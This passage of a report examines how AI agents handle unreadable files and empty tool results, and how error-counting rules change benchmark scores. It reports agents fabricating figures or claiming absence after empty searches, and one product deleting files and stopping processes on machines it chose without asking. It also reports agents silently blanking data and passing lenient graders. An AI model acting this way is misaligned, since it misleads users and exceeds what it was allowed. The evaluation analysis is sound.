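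The agent runs in *SilentProbe* come closer to that situation, because the service returned an empty result. The models could call the people search, see the response and call again before answering the user. In 94 runs, the last response contained no rows, although the true answer was in the millions. The agent tried again in 11 of these runs (12%) and never succeeded. It told the user that there were no such people in 41% of the 94 runs and made up a figure in 12%. One model answered after an empty search that "5–7 million people" work in engineering roles at US companies.

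One model looking for security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but these retries understandably failed because the service's term was "it". Another model tried to repair its search by removing the department filter, which created a new silent drop and returned 42,619,384 people.

The researchers treat the 12% as the rate at which agents detected the failure, but it is probably too low because an agent can notice a problem without trying again. Most of the answers contained a hedge, and one model pointed out that the department value might need to be different but still answered 0. Kraishan counted remarks of that kind as noticing, which is one reason the two studies' rates differ so much. A hedge is better for the user than a flat "there are none", but the user then has to resolve the problem while knowing less about the search than the agent did.

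The equivalent of a false absence with a file would be if an agent got empty text from a scanned lease, looked for a break clause and told the tenant that the lease has none. If the right answer to a test question is "no" or "none", an evaluator would mark such an agent correct even though it had read none of the file.

A bad tool result can also affect the rest of a task. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 327 simulated retail tasks, each needing at least five tool calls, with 1,665 tools to choose from. In some runs they replaced a tool the agent needed with one that returned an explicit error, returned a nonsensical value or did a different job. They compared these replacements on four models, and all four were least accurate when the tool returned nonsense without an error.

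In an example from Liu and colleagues' paper, a tool that should look up the status of a refund returns "tuna". Agents passed such values on to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. They never did so after an explicit error, but an error message contains no value to pass on. A rate of 42.2% is still high for values that make no sense, and some models did worse, with 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The test environment refuses any later call that uses one of these values. Most real services have no such check, so a bad value could spread further.

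Kraishan built the faults used in testing, as did Liu and colleagues, so their results show how agents respond to a fault but not how often one occurs. *SilentProbe* makes a stronger criticism of simulated tools. A simulator that works from a service's documentation will never silently drop a filter, because no documentation mentions that the service does this. An agent can therefore look robust in a simulation and still fail on the live service.

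Models also differ in how often they abstain when they lack the information to complete a task, which matters a lot for a comparison. In *PlanBench-XL*, with no tools replaced, GPT-5.4 ended 77.3% of its failed tasks by stating that it couldn't determine the answer, while Llama-3.3-70B gave an unsupported value in 81.7% of its failures.

Part of this may come from the instructions rather than the model. Kraishan's prompt told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and the prompt in *PlanBench-XL* stated that every task could be solved. Commercial products can have similar instructions, with worse results. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, unable to find the virtual machines it was looking for, picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and deleted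 working files. OpenAI said such effects can be stronger when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) stresses persistence. An evaluator who tells every agent not to give up may therefore get more answers about unread files than ordinary users would.

### Why a low error count proves little

Counting errors is a poor way to find out whether an agent got its data, because so many failures produce no error. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a large online marketplace's internal agent, which answers business questions from the company's database. They asked it each of 50 questions three times with each of two model configurations, Fast and Reasoning.

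| | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a hard error | 1 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| Answers with real data | 21% | 73% |
| Early refusals | 73% | 0% |
| Runs that hit the limit on rounds of tool use | 0% | 16% |

Both configurations reported almost no errors, but only about a fifth of Fast's answers contained real data. Fast refused early in 73% of its runs, and users can see a refusal, so silent acceptance isn't the main cause. The result still shows that a system can run without errors and rarely do its job.

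Reasoning is the more worrying case for silent failures. It never refused early and never had a hard error, but 27% of its runs contained no real data. Some of those runs may have hit the limit on tool use. Even if every run that hit the limit contained no real data, 11% of runs would remain with no data, no error and no early refusal. Kolli and colleagues don't break down what the agent told users in those runs, so an evaluator would want to read them before calling them all silent acceptance.

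A plausible final answer doesn't show that the agent used the right data either. In one run, Reasoning gave revenue figures within about 0.3% of the expected ones, although it had used a different table from the one the company prescribes. On 41 of 50 questions, it changed the tables it used or its reading of the question between repeated runs. A grader who saw only one of the answers would have had little reason to suspect this.

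### The case for leniency, and an alternative

A service may have good reasons to ignore what it can't handle. LiteLLM offers its setting so that the same code works with many providers. If a program sends a "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, to a model that has no such control, most users would rather get an answer than an error. In some of *SilentProbe*'s tests, the service correctly interpreted an altered value that a strict service would have rejected. Similarly, someone who uploads a 40-page contract with one illegible page will usually want an answer based on the other 39.

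These are good reasons to carry on, but they don't justify failing to report what went missing. According to its documentation, LangWatch, which also passes requests on to model providers, handles an unsupported parameter in one of two ways. If the parameter only tunes the output, LangWatch removes it, sends the request and reports what it removed. If the request depends on the parameter, so that removing it would change what the caller gets, LangWatch refuses the request with an error that names the parameter and gives the reason. Developers can also set LangWatch to refuse in both cases.

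That rule would work well for files. When a user asks a question about an attached lease, the answer depends on the lease, so a product that can't read it should refuse. One illegible page in a long contract may not matter to the question, so the product could answer and mention the page. But a program often can't tell in advance which pages a question will depend on, so there is reason to mention every page it couldn't read.

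*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has run on the internal network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since September 2026. LLENS has a stricter rule for attachments. It converts an attached document to text and puts either all of that text or none of it into the model's context, without summarising or selecting excerpts. If the text is too long, the model has to open the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run code, or hand it to a second agent that reads it and reports back.

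Many systems instead search a long attachment and give the model the passages that best match the question. The LLENS team rejected this because the model might then answer as though it had read the whole document. With the 5,000-row sales workbook, LLENS would give the model every row or none, so it would never have a partial table to mistake for the full one. If the model got none, it would have to write code to add up the sales, which is a better way to get a total.

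When a scanned PDF yields no text, the model reads the pages as images. For forms, its instructions prohibit guessing unclear numbers or dates.

Enda and colleagues didn't test the all-or-none rule separately, but another of their experiments is relevant. They wrote 180 questions about hospital manuals, medical fees and clinical guidelines. Given the ten best-matching excerpts from a single search, the model answered 81.3% correctly. When it could search and read the documents itself and run code on them, it answered 97.2% correctly. The gap came mainly from questions that required it to filter or count items, where accuracy was 16.7% with excerpts and 87.8% with full access. In 21 responses to those questions, the model had received only some of the passages it needed, and all 21 were wrong.

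This supports the worry about partial text, but missing text was only part of the problem. In another 32 responses to such questions, the excerpts included every passage the model needed, and 20 of those responses were also wrong. The ability to run code may have helped just as much, since counting hundreds of items by reading them is error-prone.

The rule also protects only the text that the converter extracts. The converter in LLENS does no OCR and doesn't analyse page layout. Suppose a contract has nine typed pages and a tenth that someone signed and scanned. The typed pages yield plenty of text, so the file doesn't look like a scan, and all of that text goes into the context without the tenth page. The model could still open that page as an image, but only if it noticed that the page was missing.

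## How a missing error changes a score

An agent that answers without reading the file may earn points that an agent reporting an error would not. How much this changes a comparison depends on how many files an agent can't read, how much credit it can earn without reading them, and how the evaluator handles errors.

### Two counting rules, two rankings

Suppose two products can read the same files and use them equally well. When they can't read a file, the honest product returns an error and the silent product answers anyway. Let u be the share of tasks that include a file neither product can read, let a be the average score on the other tasks, and let g be the average credit the silent product earns on the tasks with unreadable files. Both a and g can be shares of correct answers or of rubric points.

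If the evaluator counts an error as a failure, the scores are

honest = (1 − u)a

silent = (1 − u)a + ug

and the silent product leads by ug. If the evaluator leaves errors out of the denominator, the honest product's score is (1 − u)a ÷ (1 − u), which is just a. The silent product's score stays the same, because it returned no errors to leave out. The difference becomes

silent − honest = u(g − a)

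so the silent product leads only if g is greater than a.

In an example with 100 tasks, two products each receive 20 files they can't read (u = 0.2). Both score 70% on the other 80 files (a = 0.7), which earns them 56 points. The product that reports no errors also scores 25% on the unreadable files (g = 0.25), which adds 5 points and brings its score to 61%. The product that reports errors scores 56% if the evaluator counts errors as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out. The product that reports no errors is therefore either five points ahead or nine points behind, depending only on how the evaluator treats errors.

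The result also depends heavily on g.

| Credit without reading (g) | Silent product's score | Its lead if errors count as failures | Its lead if the evaluator leaves errors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 0 | −14 |
| 0.25 | 61% | +5 | −9 |
| 0.7 | 70% | +14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 74% | +18 | +4 |
| 1 | 76% | +20 | +6 |

Leaving a task out of an average has the same effect as giving the product its usual score, a, on that task. An error therefore counts as a if the task is left out and as 0 if it is scored as a failure, while an answer given without reading the file counts as g. Whether an error should count as 0 or a depends on what the score is for.

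The rule for counting errors can also rank the weaker product first. Suppose the product that reports errors scores 75% on the files it can read, and the silent product scores 70%. If errors count as failures, the first product gets 60% overall and ranks below the silent product, which gets 61%. If the first product instead scores only 65% on the files it can read, and the evaluator leaves errors out, it ranks above the silent product by 65% to 61%.

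Products also rarely support exactly the same files. Suppose the product that reports errors can read 90 of the 100 files, the silent product can read only 80, and both get 70% of the files they can read right. If errors count as failures, the product that reports them scores 63% and ranks first. But if g, the share of unreadable files that the silent product gets right anyway, were 0.4, the silent product would score 64% and rank first, although it read fewer files and was no better with the ones it did read.

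With 100 tasks, a five-point lead could easily be luck, since a score of 61% has a standard error of about five points. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck, but the product that reports no error would still have its extra points.

If errors count as failures, a vendor that repairs its file reader gains an average of 0.7 points per newly readable file for a product that reports errors, but only 0.45 for a silent one, which already averaged 0.25 on those files. If g is greater than a, the repair lowers the silent product's score.

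The formulas assume that an honest product earns nothing after an error, which may be too pessimistic for longer tasks. An agent might report that it can't open the sales workbook, deliver an empty template for the sales report and still earn the points for layout. If such work earns h on average, the silent product's lead under the stricter rule falls from ug to u(g − h). The formulas also assume that a wrong answer scores no lower than a missing one. That holds in Tambi and colleagues' benchmark of scanned Treasury records, where an abstention scores the same as a wrong figure, so a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

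### A reversal in real results

Tambi and colleagues' October 2026 runs show a ranking that depends on the counting rule, although the cause was a time limit and not unreadable files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first by solving 64.8% of its 210 attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 60.0%. But Argon ran out of time without answering in more than a quarter of its attempts. When it did give a number, it was right 83% of the time, against 69% for Opus. So Opus leads if a missing answer counts as a failure, and Argon leads if it doesn't count. (The gap between their official scores isn't statistically significant.)

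Argon timed out 58 times and solved ten fewer attempts than Opus. If it had guessed instead of timing out and been right in 11 of the 58, it would have ranked first. That requires a g of only 0.19, though even this is hard to reach when the answers are exact figures. Argon's own work contained the right answer in 7 of the 58 attempts, so it would have stayed second even if it had reported that answer every time.

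A missing error can also make an agent look worse than it is. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, audited the code of an older benchmark called AppWorld and found that failures at the model's provider can use up the steps an agent is allowed. AppWorld then scores the attempt as usual, so the agent loses points it might have earned because of a failure it didn't cause. The final score doesn't show this loss, or the unearned points an agent gets from silent acceptance.

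### Where credit without reading comes from

The simplest source of g is luck. An agent that picks at random among four options has a g of 0.25, the value in the example. Luck can also make g greater than a. If an evaluator asks yes-or-no questions about leases and the right answer is "no" for 90% of them, an agent that always answers "no" has a g of 0.9 without reading any leases.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap programs. Agents sometimes deliver incomplete results, so the researchers fill each gap with an answer that carries no information about the item, such as a random label or a confidence of 0.5. Because these answers can earn points by luck, the researchers then rescale the scores so that an agent giving only such answers gets zero. This removes the credit for blind guessing, but an agent that cannot read a file and reports no error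 can often do better than guess blindly, because it still has the question, its training data and perhaps the web.

A lucky guess is much less likely when the question asks for an exact figure. Tambi and colleagues found that four of Grok 4.7's credited answers give figures that appear in no tool output. The grader passed them because it checks only the number. Any right answers among the 36 that Grok gave before reading a page should be among these four, so its g on those attempts was at most about 4/36, or 0.11.

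Even a little credit can change a ranking when scores are close. Grok solved 38 attempts and GPT-5.6 Terra, which came last, solved 35. Without the four answers, Grok would have solved 34 and come last. Grok had a working document reader, so this wasn't silent acceptance, but the grader would have treated the same answers the same way if Grok had lacked one. The paper doesn't trace where the figures came from. Memory seems more likely than luck, because the accepted ranges are narrow and large models have memorised many historical financial statistics.

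An agent can also find the same information somewhere else. Tambi and colleagues turned off web search, but the agents could still reach the internet from the command line. The researchers checked 27 passing attempts that had reached outside sites. They failed 13 because the agents had found the figures outside the archive, for instance in a statute or in a duplicate of the scanned volume. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have given credit for all 13, more than three times the number of unexplained figures from Grok.

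*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduces KNOWS, a benchmark in which an agent researches a topic on the web and produces a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. To try to rule out answers from memory, a program checks whether the pages the agent visited could have supplied the information in the finished work. This works only if the product reveals the list of visited pages. Perplexity's Comet, the best performer, didn't reveal this list, so it failed 114 evaluation steps for which it may well have read the pages.

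#### Points that the instruction gives away

An agent that hasn't read the file can earn more credit when it is graded with a rubric, because rubrics reward many things besides facts from the file. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes about 4,000 office tasks built from real files to train agents, with an average of 15.3 rubric items per task. Some items concern content, such as a correct total, and others concern form, such as the file format, the sections or the number of charts. The researchers also traced every specific number in the rubrics to see where an agent could find it.

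| Where the number appears | Share of numbers |
|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 41.9% |
| Only in the attached files | 39.0% |
| In neither, so the agent has to compute it | 19.1% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that an agent has to read and process the files to satisfy the rubric. This is right for a full score, but an agent that never opens a file has still seen about two fifths of the numbers.

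That doesn't make g equal to 0.42, because the table counts numbers, not points. An item can use a number from the instruction and still need the file. If a user asks for the ten largest customers, the "ten" comes from the instruction, but the names have to come from the file. Conversely, an item about form may contain no number, and an agent can often meet it without any data. In the Raiven benchmark, Gemini earned 0.6 this way with two empty chart panels.

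Agents do submit work like this. In one of Pan and colleagues' tasks, agents had to write a report on materials tests using measurements in a spreadsheet. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the team later trained, couldn't find the values and wrote the report with dummy evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro inspected the file more closely, but turned key measurements into empty values without saying so and produced blank charts.

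The same small model scored 32.4% on GDPval, where a judging model applied rubrics to the finished work, and 2.2% on OfficeQA, where the answers are specific figures from documents. We would expect a difference in this direction if rubrics give more credit for work done without reading the files. This is weak evidence, though, because the two tests also differ in difficulty, and about a third of GDPval's tasks have no reference file to read.

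Training on rubric scores made Pan and colleagues' agents less likely to skip the files and polish the layout, even though the reward seems to encourage this. An agent got zero if it delivered no file and otherwise got its share of the rubric points. Pan and colleagues measured how often an agent that hit an error while building its deliverable went on to write the file without fixing the error.

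| Stage of training | Wrote the file despite an unfixed error |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55% |
| After imitating a stronger model | 16% |
| After rewards based on rubrics | 11% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, but the rubric rewards added to it. They also reduced the share of tasks in which the agent's own code hid an error, for example by substituting a default value, from 4.1% to 0.9%. This fits the formulas, in which an agent gains a − g by reading a file. Training for a high score therefore favours reading as long as the rubric gives clearly more points for the right data than for a neat layout.

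Training can still discourage an agent from admitting that it has no way to read a file. The agent cannot score a in that case, so it can only choose between g and the score for admitting this. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that their search tool couldn't help them answer. One of them, Search-R1, had been trained with a reward for exact matches that gave no credit for "unknown". Even when the tool refused to return results, Search-R1 abstained in under 1% of episodes and gave a wrong answer in 94%.

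The reward probably isn't the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also abstained in only 3.2% of cases after a refusal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models averaged 83.7%. The study doesn't report a reward like Search-R1's for any of these five.

#### Points from a lenient grader

A grader can add to g by passing answers that it should fail or hasn't checked. Gill and colleagues measured one form of this. Their evaluator programs divide each task into steps and mark each step as passed or failed. The researchers recorded the basis for each of 2,508 verdicts on Comet's work. They call a verdict an "unchecked pass" if the step passed without a substantive check, for example because there was nothing to verify, a source was unreachable or the reference data was missing.

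Ten steps, or 0.4%, were unchecked passes. In another 158 steps the intended check never ran, but the program recorded a failure, most often because something it needed was missing from Comet's work. KNOWS is therefore much more likely to fail a step it can't check than to pass it, and unchecked passes add almost nothing to Comet's score. Ordinary marking errors probably matter more. When an expert judged 100 steps independently, the programs' marks matched the expert's on 82% of them. The paper doesn't report how many of the disagreements were undeserved passes.

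Other benchmarks are less strict. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that in seven of them a pass didn't reliably mean that the agent had done the task. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, sometimes looked for the right text anywhere in a reply and ignored the rest. An agent that hasn't read a lease would benefit from such a rule by naming several possible rents. Problems with WebArena's graders raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

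Even a strict grader misses an unreported file failure if it checks only the answer. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests agents that have permission to see only some of the relevant documents. Its simple baseline always answers from the documents it can see and ignores the missing ones. The researchers argue that this baseline would stay competitive if they scored only answer accuracy, as long as the visible documents supported a polished response. It fails their benchmark because they also score whether an agent reports the gap.

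### When doing nothing passes

In some tests the right response is to change nothing, so an agent can pass without reading anything, and g is close to 1.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) found an example in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow the customer to change. The benchmark counted these as solved if the agent left the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing passed all of them and scored 38% on the airline tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which could look up bookings and read the rules, scored 35%.

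The idle agent scored only 6% on the shop tasks, because only 6% of those requests were impossible. The same behaviour beat a real agent on τ-bench's airline tasks, so g depends on the tasks as well as the product. An evaluator who measured g on the shop tasks would have badly underestimated it for the airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues found a related fault in WebArena, where the judging model accepted empty replies to tasks that have no answer.

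An agent still needs to tell a customer when a requested change is impossible. A benchmark can test for this by checking the agent's reply as well as the database. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, which simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Slack, an attempt has to pass every check that applies to the task. Some checks examine the final state of the services, and another compares the agent's last message with a reference response. An agent that correctly made no change could still fail if it didn't tell the user that the change was impossible.

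Yang and colleagues also wrote tasks in which only the user knows a necessary fact, such as the preferred time for a family dinner. The agent has to ask a simulated user for this fact, but in 29.5% of attempts it never did. This resembles answering without the file, but a guess scores very little here because it would have to match the user's preferred time.

Safety tests are more exposed to the problem because passing them often means not doing something. *ClawsBench* (2026) measures both safety and task success for office agents in simulated workspaces. When agents had no documentation for their tools, their rates of unsafe actions were between 0 and 5.5%. The paper attributes these rates to most agents being unable to find their tools, not to good judgement. The agents also completed few tasks, at most 8% with one harness and 30% with others. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made a single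 tool call, got an empty result and told the user it had no access to email, although the email tools were available. An evaluator who saw only the safety score would have considered this run a success.

Another approach is to record why an agent didn't act. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports October 2025 tests of five browser agents on abusive requests, and counts refusals separately from cases of a "missing feature", where only a functional limitation stopped the agent. Without this distinction, a product that could do less would look more cautious. The report also leaves out items marked "N/A", so the totals range from 16 to 19 cases per product and the raw counts aren't directly comparable. hCaptcha sells protection against automated visitors and has an interest in making agents look dangerous, but the distinction is still useful.

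Programs that search code for security flaws have a similar problem. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) points out that a report with no findings usually looks the same whether the code was clean or the program never analysed it. Tests of whether agents resist hostile instructions on web pages can also mislead. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found about 70% of such instructions in parts of a page that browsers don't display, so an agent that never reads those parts could look robust without any defence.

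When g is 1, excluding errors from the score no longer protects the agent that reports them. Suppose a safety test has 100 web pages, and two agents each resist the hostile text on 70% of the pages they can read. If neither can read 20 of the pages, the agent that reports errors scores 70% and the silent one scores 76%. An agent that could read none of the pages and never reported an error would score 100%. If its vendor then fixed the page reader, its score would fall to 70%, and the update would appear to have made the agent less safe.

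## How to count inputs that a product cannot process

Even if every product reports all its errors, an evaluator has to decide how an error affects the score. The evaluator can count the input as a failure, drop it for the product that failed, drop it for every product, or report how many inputs each product processed alongside its score on those inputs.

Each rule suits a different question, and the choice of rule can change which product scores higher. Suppose product A processes 90 of 100 files and answers 63 correctly. Product B processes only 60 of those files and answers 51 correctly. A also processes all 60 files that B processes and answers 54 correctly.

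| Rule | Question it suits | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as a failure | How much of the whole job will the product get right? | 63% | 51% |
| Drop for that product only | How often is it right on the files it processes? | 70% | 85% |
| Keep only the common subset | Which product is better on files they can all process? | 90% | 85% |
| Report coverage and conditional accuracy | How much does it process, and how well? | 90% processed, 70% of those right | 60% processed, 85% of those right |

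Product A processes more files than product B and does better on the files they both process. But if the evaluator drops the files that each product couldn't process, B scores 15 points higher, because its 60 files are the easy ones. A also processed the other 30 files and got only 9 of them right.

### Counting failures or dropping them

In *Accuracy of AI Tools in the Diagnosis of Benign, Potentially Malignant...*, Monteiro, Lima and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers both ways. On 24 June 2025 they gave 30 photographs of mouth lesions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini Pro and Microsoft Copilot Pro. Ten showed benign lumps, ten conditions that can turn into cancer, and ten cancers. ChatGPT processed all 30, Gemini 27 and Copilot 18.

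The first figure in each cell counts an unprocessed photograph as wrong, and the second leaves it out.

| Question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the most likely diagnosis? | 53.3% → 53.3% | 30.0% → 33.3% | 23.3% → 38.9% |
| Is the lesion suspicious for cancer? | 66.7% → 66.7% | 70.0% → 77.8% | 23.3% → 38.9% |
| Which further tests would help? | 100% → 100% | 76.7% → 85.2% | 56.7% → 94.4% |

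Dropping the failures raises Copilot's score on the cancer question by almost 16 points but leaves the order unchanged. On the other two questions, it moves Copilot ahead of Gemini. ChatGPT's lead over Copilot on the cancer question was statistically significant only when failures were counted. The test used only 30 photographs and one attempt at each, so the results do not reliably rank the products, and all three have changed since.

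Copilot failed to process seven of the ten photographs of cancers but only five of the other 20. Monteiro and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to restrictions like content moderation, which classed some photographs as sensitive. As a result, cancers made up only a sixth of the photographs Copilot processed, compared with a third of the full set. It didn't recognise any of the three cancers it processed as suspicious.

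One partial fix is to score each group of photographs separately and give the groups equal weight. On the cancer question, Copilot was right on six of seven benign lumps, one of eight potentially malignant conditions and none of three cancers. The average of those three rates is 33%, compared with 39% when all the photographs are pooled. So about six of the 16 points that Copilot gained came from having fewer cancers to judge. This correction is rough because three cancer photographs stand in for ten.

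It makes sense to count the failures when a dentist is choosing a product, because the dentist can't choose which lesions patients have. A researcher studying how well the underlying models recognise lesions has more reason to exclude those failures, since a moderation filter's behaviour is not evidence of that ability.

Neither rule captures the difference between a failure and a wrong answer. A dentist who gets an error loses a minute and knows to look elsewhere, but one who reads that a cancer isn't suspicious may send the patient home. Counting failures as wrong gives both the same score, so a vendor can gain by making the product guess, as the formulas for credit without reading showed. If Copilot had answered "No" to the cancer question for all 12 photographs it couldn't process, it would have gained five correct answers and scored 40% instead of 23%, but it would also have wrongly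 cleared seven more cancers.

If failures are dropped from the score, a vendor can game the rule by rejecting whatever its product is likely to get wrong. If Copilot had processed only the seven benign lumps and rejected everything else, including every cancer, it would have scored 86% on the cancer question, the highest of the three products.

Readers can easily overlook dropped cases, as an older study shows. In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 230 scans from an emergency department. They reported that it identified the type of imaging (CT, X-ray or ultrasound) correctly in 100% of cases, or 221 out of 221, but they had left out nine scans for which the model gave no answer. Counting those nine as failures lowers the figure to 96%.

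| What the model had to identify | Not answered (of 230) | Accuracy with non-answers dropped | Accuracy with non-answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of imaging | 9 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Part of the body | 13 | 87.1% | 82.2% |
| Disease, or its absence | 14 | 35.2% | 33.0% |

The differences are small because the model answered at least 94% of the time on every question. But the missing answers again fell mostly on the hard cases. Eight of the 14 scans without an answer about disease were ultrasounds, where the model was right only 9% of the time when it did answer. Brin and colleagues give the counts in their abstract, which readers need to redo the calculation because the "100%" figure alone isn't enough.

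These non-answers were also abstentions, such as "unknown" or a statement that the model couldn't interpret medical images, rather than software errors. The arithmetic is the same for both, but rewording the question may eliminate an abstention and usually won't make an unsupported file type readable.

### Deciding in advance, and cases nobody can answer

An evaluator who sees the results before deciding how to count unprocessed inputs can choose the rule that favours a preferred product. Kazimierczak, Sultani and colleagues (2026), in *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, avoided this by deciding beforehand to count an output of "N/A" as an error. They tested version 1.0 of Diagnocat, a commercial product that analyses three-dimensional dental X-rays, on scans from 59 patients, and compared its classifications with an orthodontist's. They chose this rule because an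 "N/A" came without explanation and gave a clinician nothing to act on.

One study of Diagnocat reported completeness, the share of patients for whom the product gave a classification, separately from its agreement with the orthodontist. Diagnocat classified how the upper and lower jaws relate in three of the 59 patients. All three classifications were right, so its accuracy was 100% if failures are excluded and 5% if they are counted as wrong. The 100% is weak evidence of accuracy even for the cases it can classify, because a product that is right 30% of the time would get three out of three in about one test in 37.

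The rule worked less well for the Angle class, which describes how the first molars meet. Diagnocat gave no class for 25 patients, and the orthodontist gave none for 15 of them either. Ten of those 15 had no first permanent molars to classify, four were still losing their milk teeth, and one patient's molars didn't meet. "N/A" was the right output for all 15, so counting it as an error would be unfair.

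This also makes the study's overall figure for the Angle class hard to interpret. Kazimierczak and colleagues report that Diagnocat and the orthodontist agreed on 28 of 59 patients, or 47.5%, with "N/A" included as a valid outcome. If those 28 include the 15 patients whom neither could classify, Diagnocat was right on only 13 of the 34 patients it did classify, or 38%. But according to the methods section, "N/A" counts as incorrect for this measure. If so, all 28 agreements are among those 34 patients, and Diagnocat was right on 82% of them.

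The evaluator needs to decide which tasks are possible before looking at any product's output. If a scan is so dark that no person can read it, abstaining is the right answer and should earn credit. If a person can read the scan but the product can't, that counts as a failure by the product.

### Older rules from medicine and face recognition

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer, because some scans come out blurred and some biopsies contain too few cells. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, guidance on writing up medical studies, notes that for some tests up to 40% of results are indeterminate, meaning neither positive nor negative.

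STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, lets researchers choose how to handle indeterminate results and missing data. Two of the 30 items in *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) require them to state how they did so. Kazimierczak and colleagues credit STARD guidance for their decision to treat "N/A" as a failure, but the checklist doesn't prescribe that.

*Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* checked 114 accuracy studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019 and found that fewer than 20% explained how they had handled indeterminate results.

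*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, another medical paper, does recommend a rule. It advises authors to report positive, negative and indeterminate results separately, in a table with three rows and two columns, and then to run an "intention to diagnose" analysis, which counts an indeterminate result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't. Monteiro and colleagues did the same when they counted unprocessed photographs as wrong. Gemini's answers to their cancer question can be set out in the same three-by-two table.

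| Gemini's answer | Cancer (10 photographs) | No cancer (20 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 6 | 4 |
| Not suspicious | 2 | 15 |
| No result | 2 | 1 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test detects. With failures dropped, Gemini's sensitivity is 6/8 (75%), higher than ChatGPT's 70%. Under intention to diagnose, which counts failures as wrong answers, Gemini's sensitivity is 6/10 (60%), lower than ChatGPT's. Gemini's specificity, the share of people without cancer whom the test correctly clears, falls from 15/19 (79%) to 15/20 (75%).

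Intention to diagnose is deliberately harsh, since any consistent way of handling the missing results would give better scores. For example, if a cautious dentist treated every photograph without a result as suspicious, Gemini and the dentist together would flag eight of the ten cancers, with specificity still at 75%. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which pooled studies of heart scans, therefore describes the method as a worst-case scenario.

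Excluding unreadable inputs can change results a great deal, even when many studies are pooled. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach...*, pooled results for one kind of heart scan. They calculated the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is in people with the disease than in people without it. The ratio was 9.1 when they excluded unreadable scans and 4.4 when they included them, which made a positive scan about half as informative.

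*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reached a different conclusion after re-analysing 26 of these studies with a statistical model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates were close to those from excluding the scans. The two analyses are compatible if they measure different things. A model of missing data estimates how accurate the test is when it works, while intention to diagnose describes the results a hospital gets if it sends every patient for the scan. Someone buying an AI agent is usually in the hospital's position.

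Face recognition software also receives inputs it can't process. It turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers it can compare with other templates. If it can't produce one, perhaps because it finds no face, this is a "failure to enrol". An evaluator testing software that searches a database of faces can keep such photographs in the results and treat each missing template as matching nobody.

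A photograph that the software can't process counts as an error if the person is in the database, because the search misses them, but as a correct result if they aren't, because the failure can't produce a false match. Software that fails on a tenth of photographs will therefore have roughly a tenth fewer false matches. Under intention to diagnose, the failure would count as wrong in both cases.

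Counting an unreadable photograph as a non-match suits access control, where users want the software to recognise them. It doesn't suit detecting visa fraud, because an applicant could escape a match by submitting a bad photograph. The same caution applies to tasks that an agent can pass by finding nothing, because it would get credit for a contract it couldn't open.

### Keeping only the inputs every product can process

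A common subset gives every product the same tasks, so no product can benefit from rejecting the hard ones. The main drawback is the number of tasks it removes. If ten products each fail on a tenth of the files, and their failures are unrelated, only about 35 of every 100 files remain (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In the oral-lesion study, the common subset would have at most 18 photographs, including at most three of cancers.

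*HEUREKABENCH* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) compared three agents that analyse data from individual cells. BixBench-Agent crashed on large datasets and CellVoyager was slow and expensive, so the comparison used only questions about datasets smaller than 750 MB, which all three agents could handle. That left 22 of 50 open questions and 18 of 50 multiple-choice questions.

The third agent, Biomni, could run on everything, so its scores show how the subset differs from the full benchmark. All the scores below are for agents using Claude Sonnet 4.

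| Agent and questions | Open questions (marked from 1 to 5) | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench-Agent, subset | 2.34 | 44% |
| CellVoyager, subset | 2.03 | 28% |
| Biomni, subset | 2.31 | 50% |
| Biomni, all questions | 2.58 | 44% |

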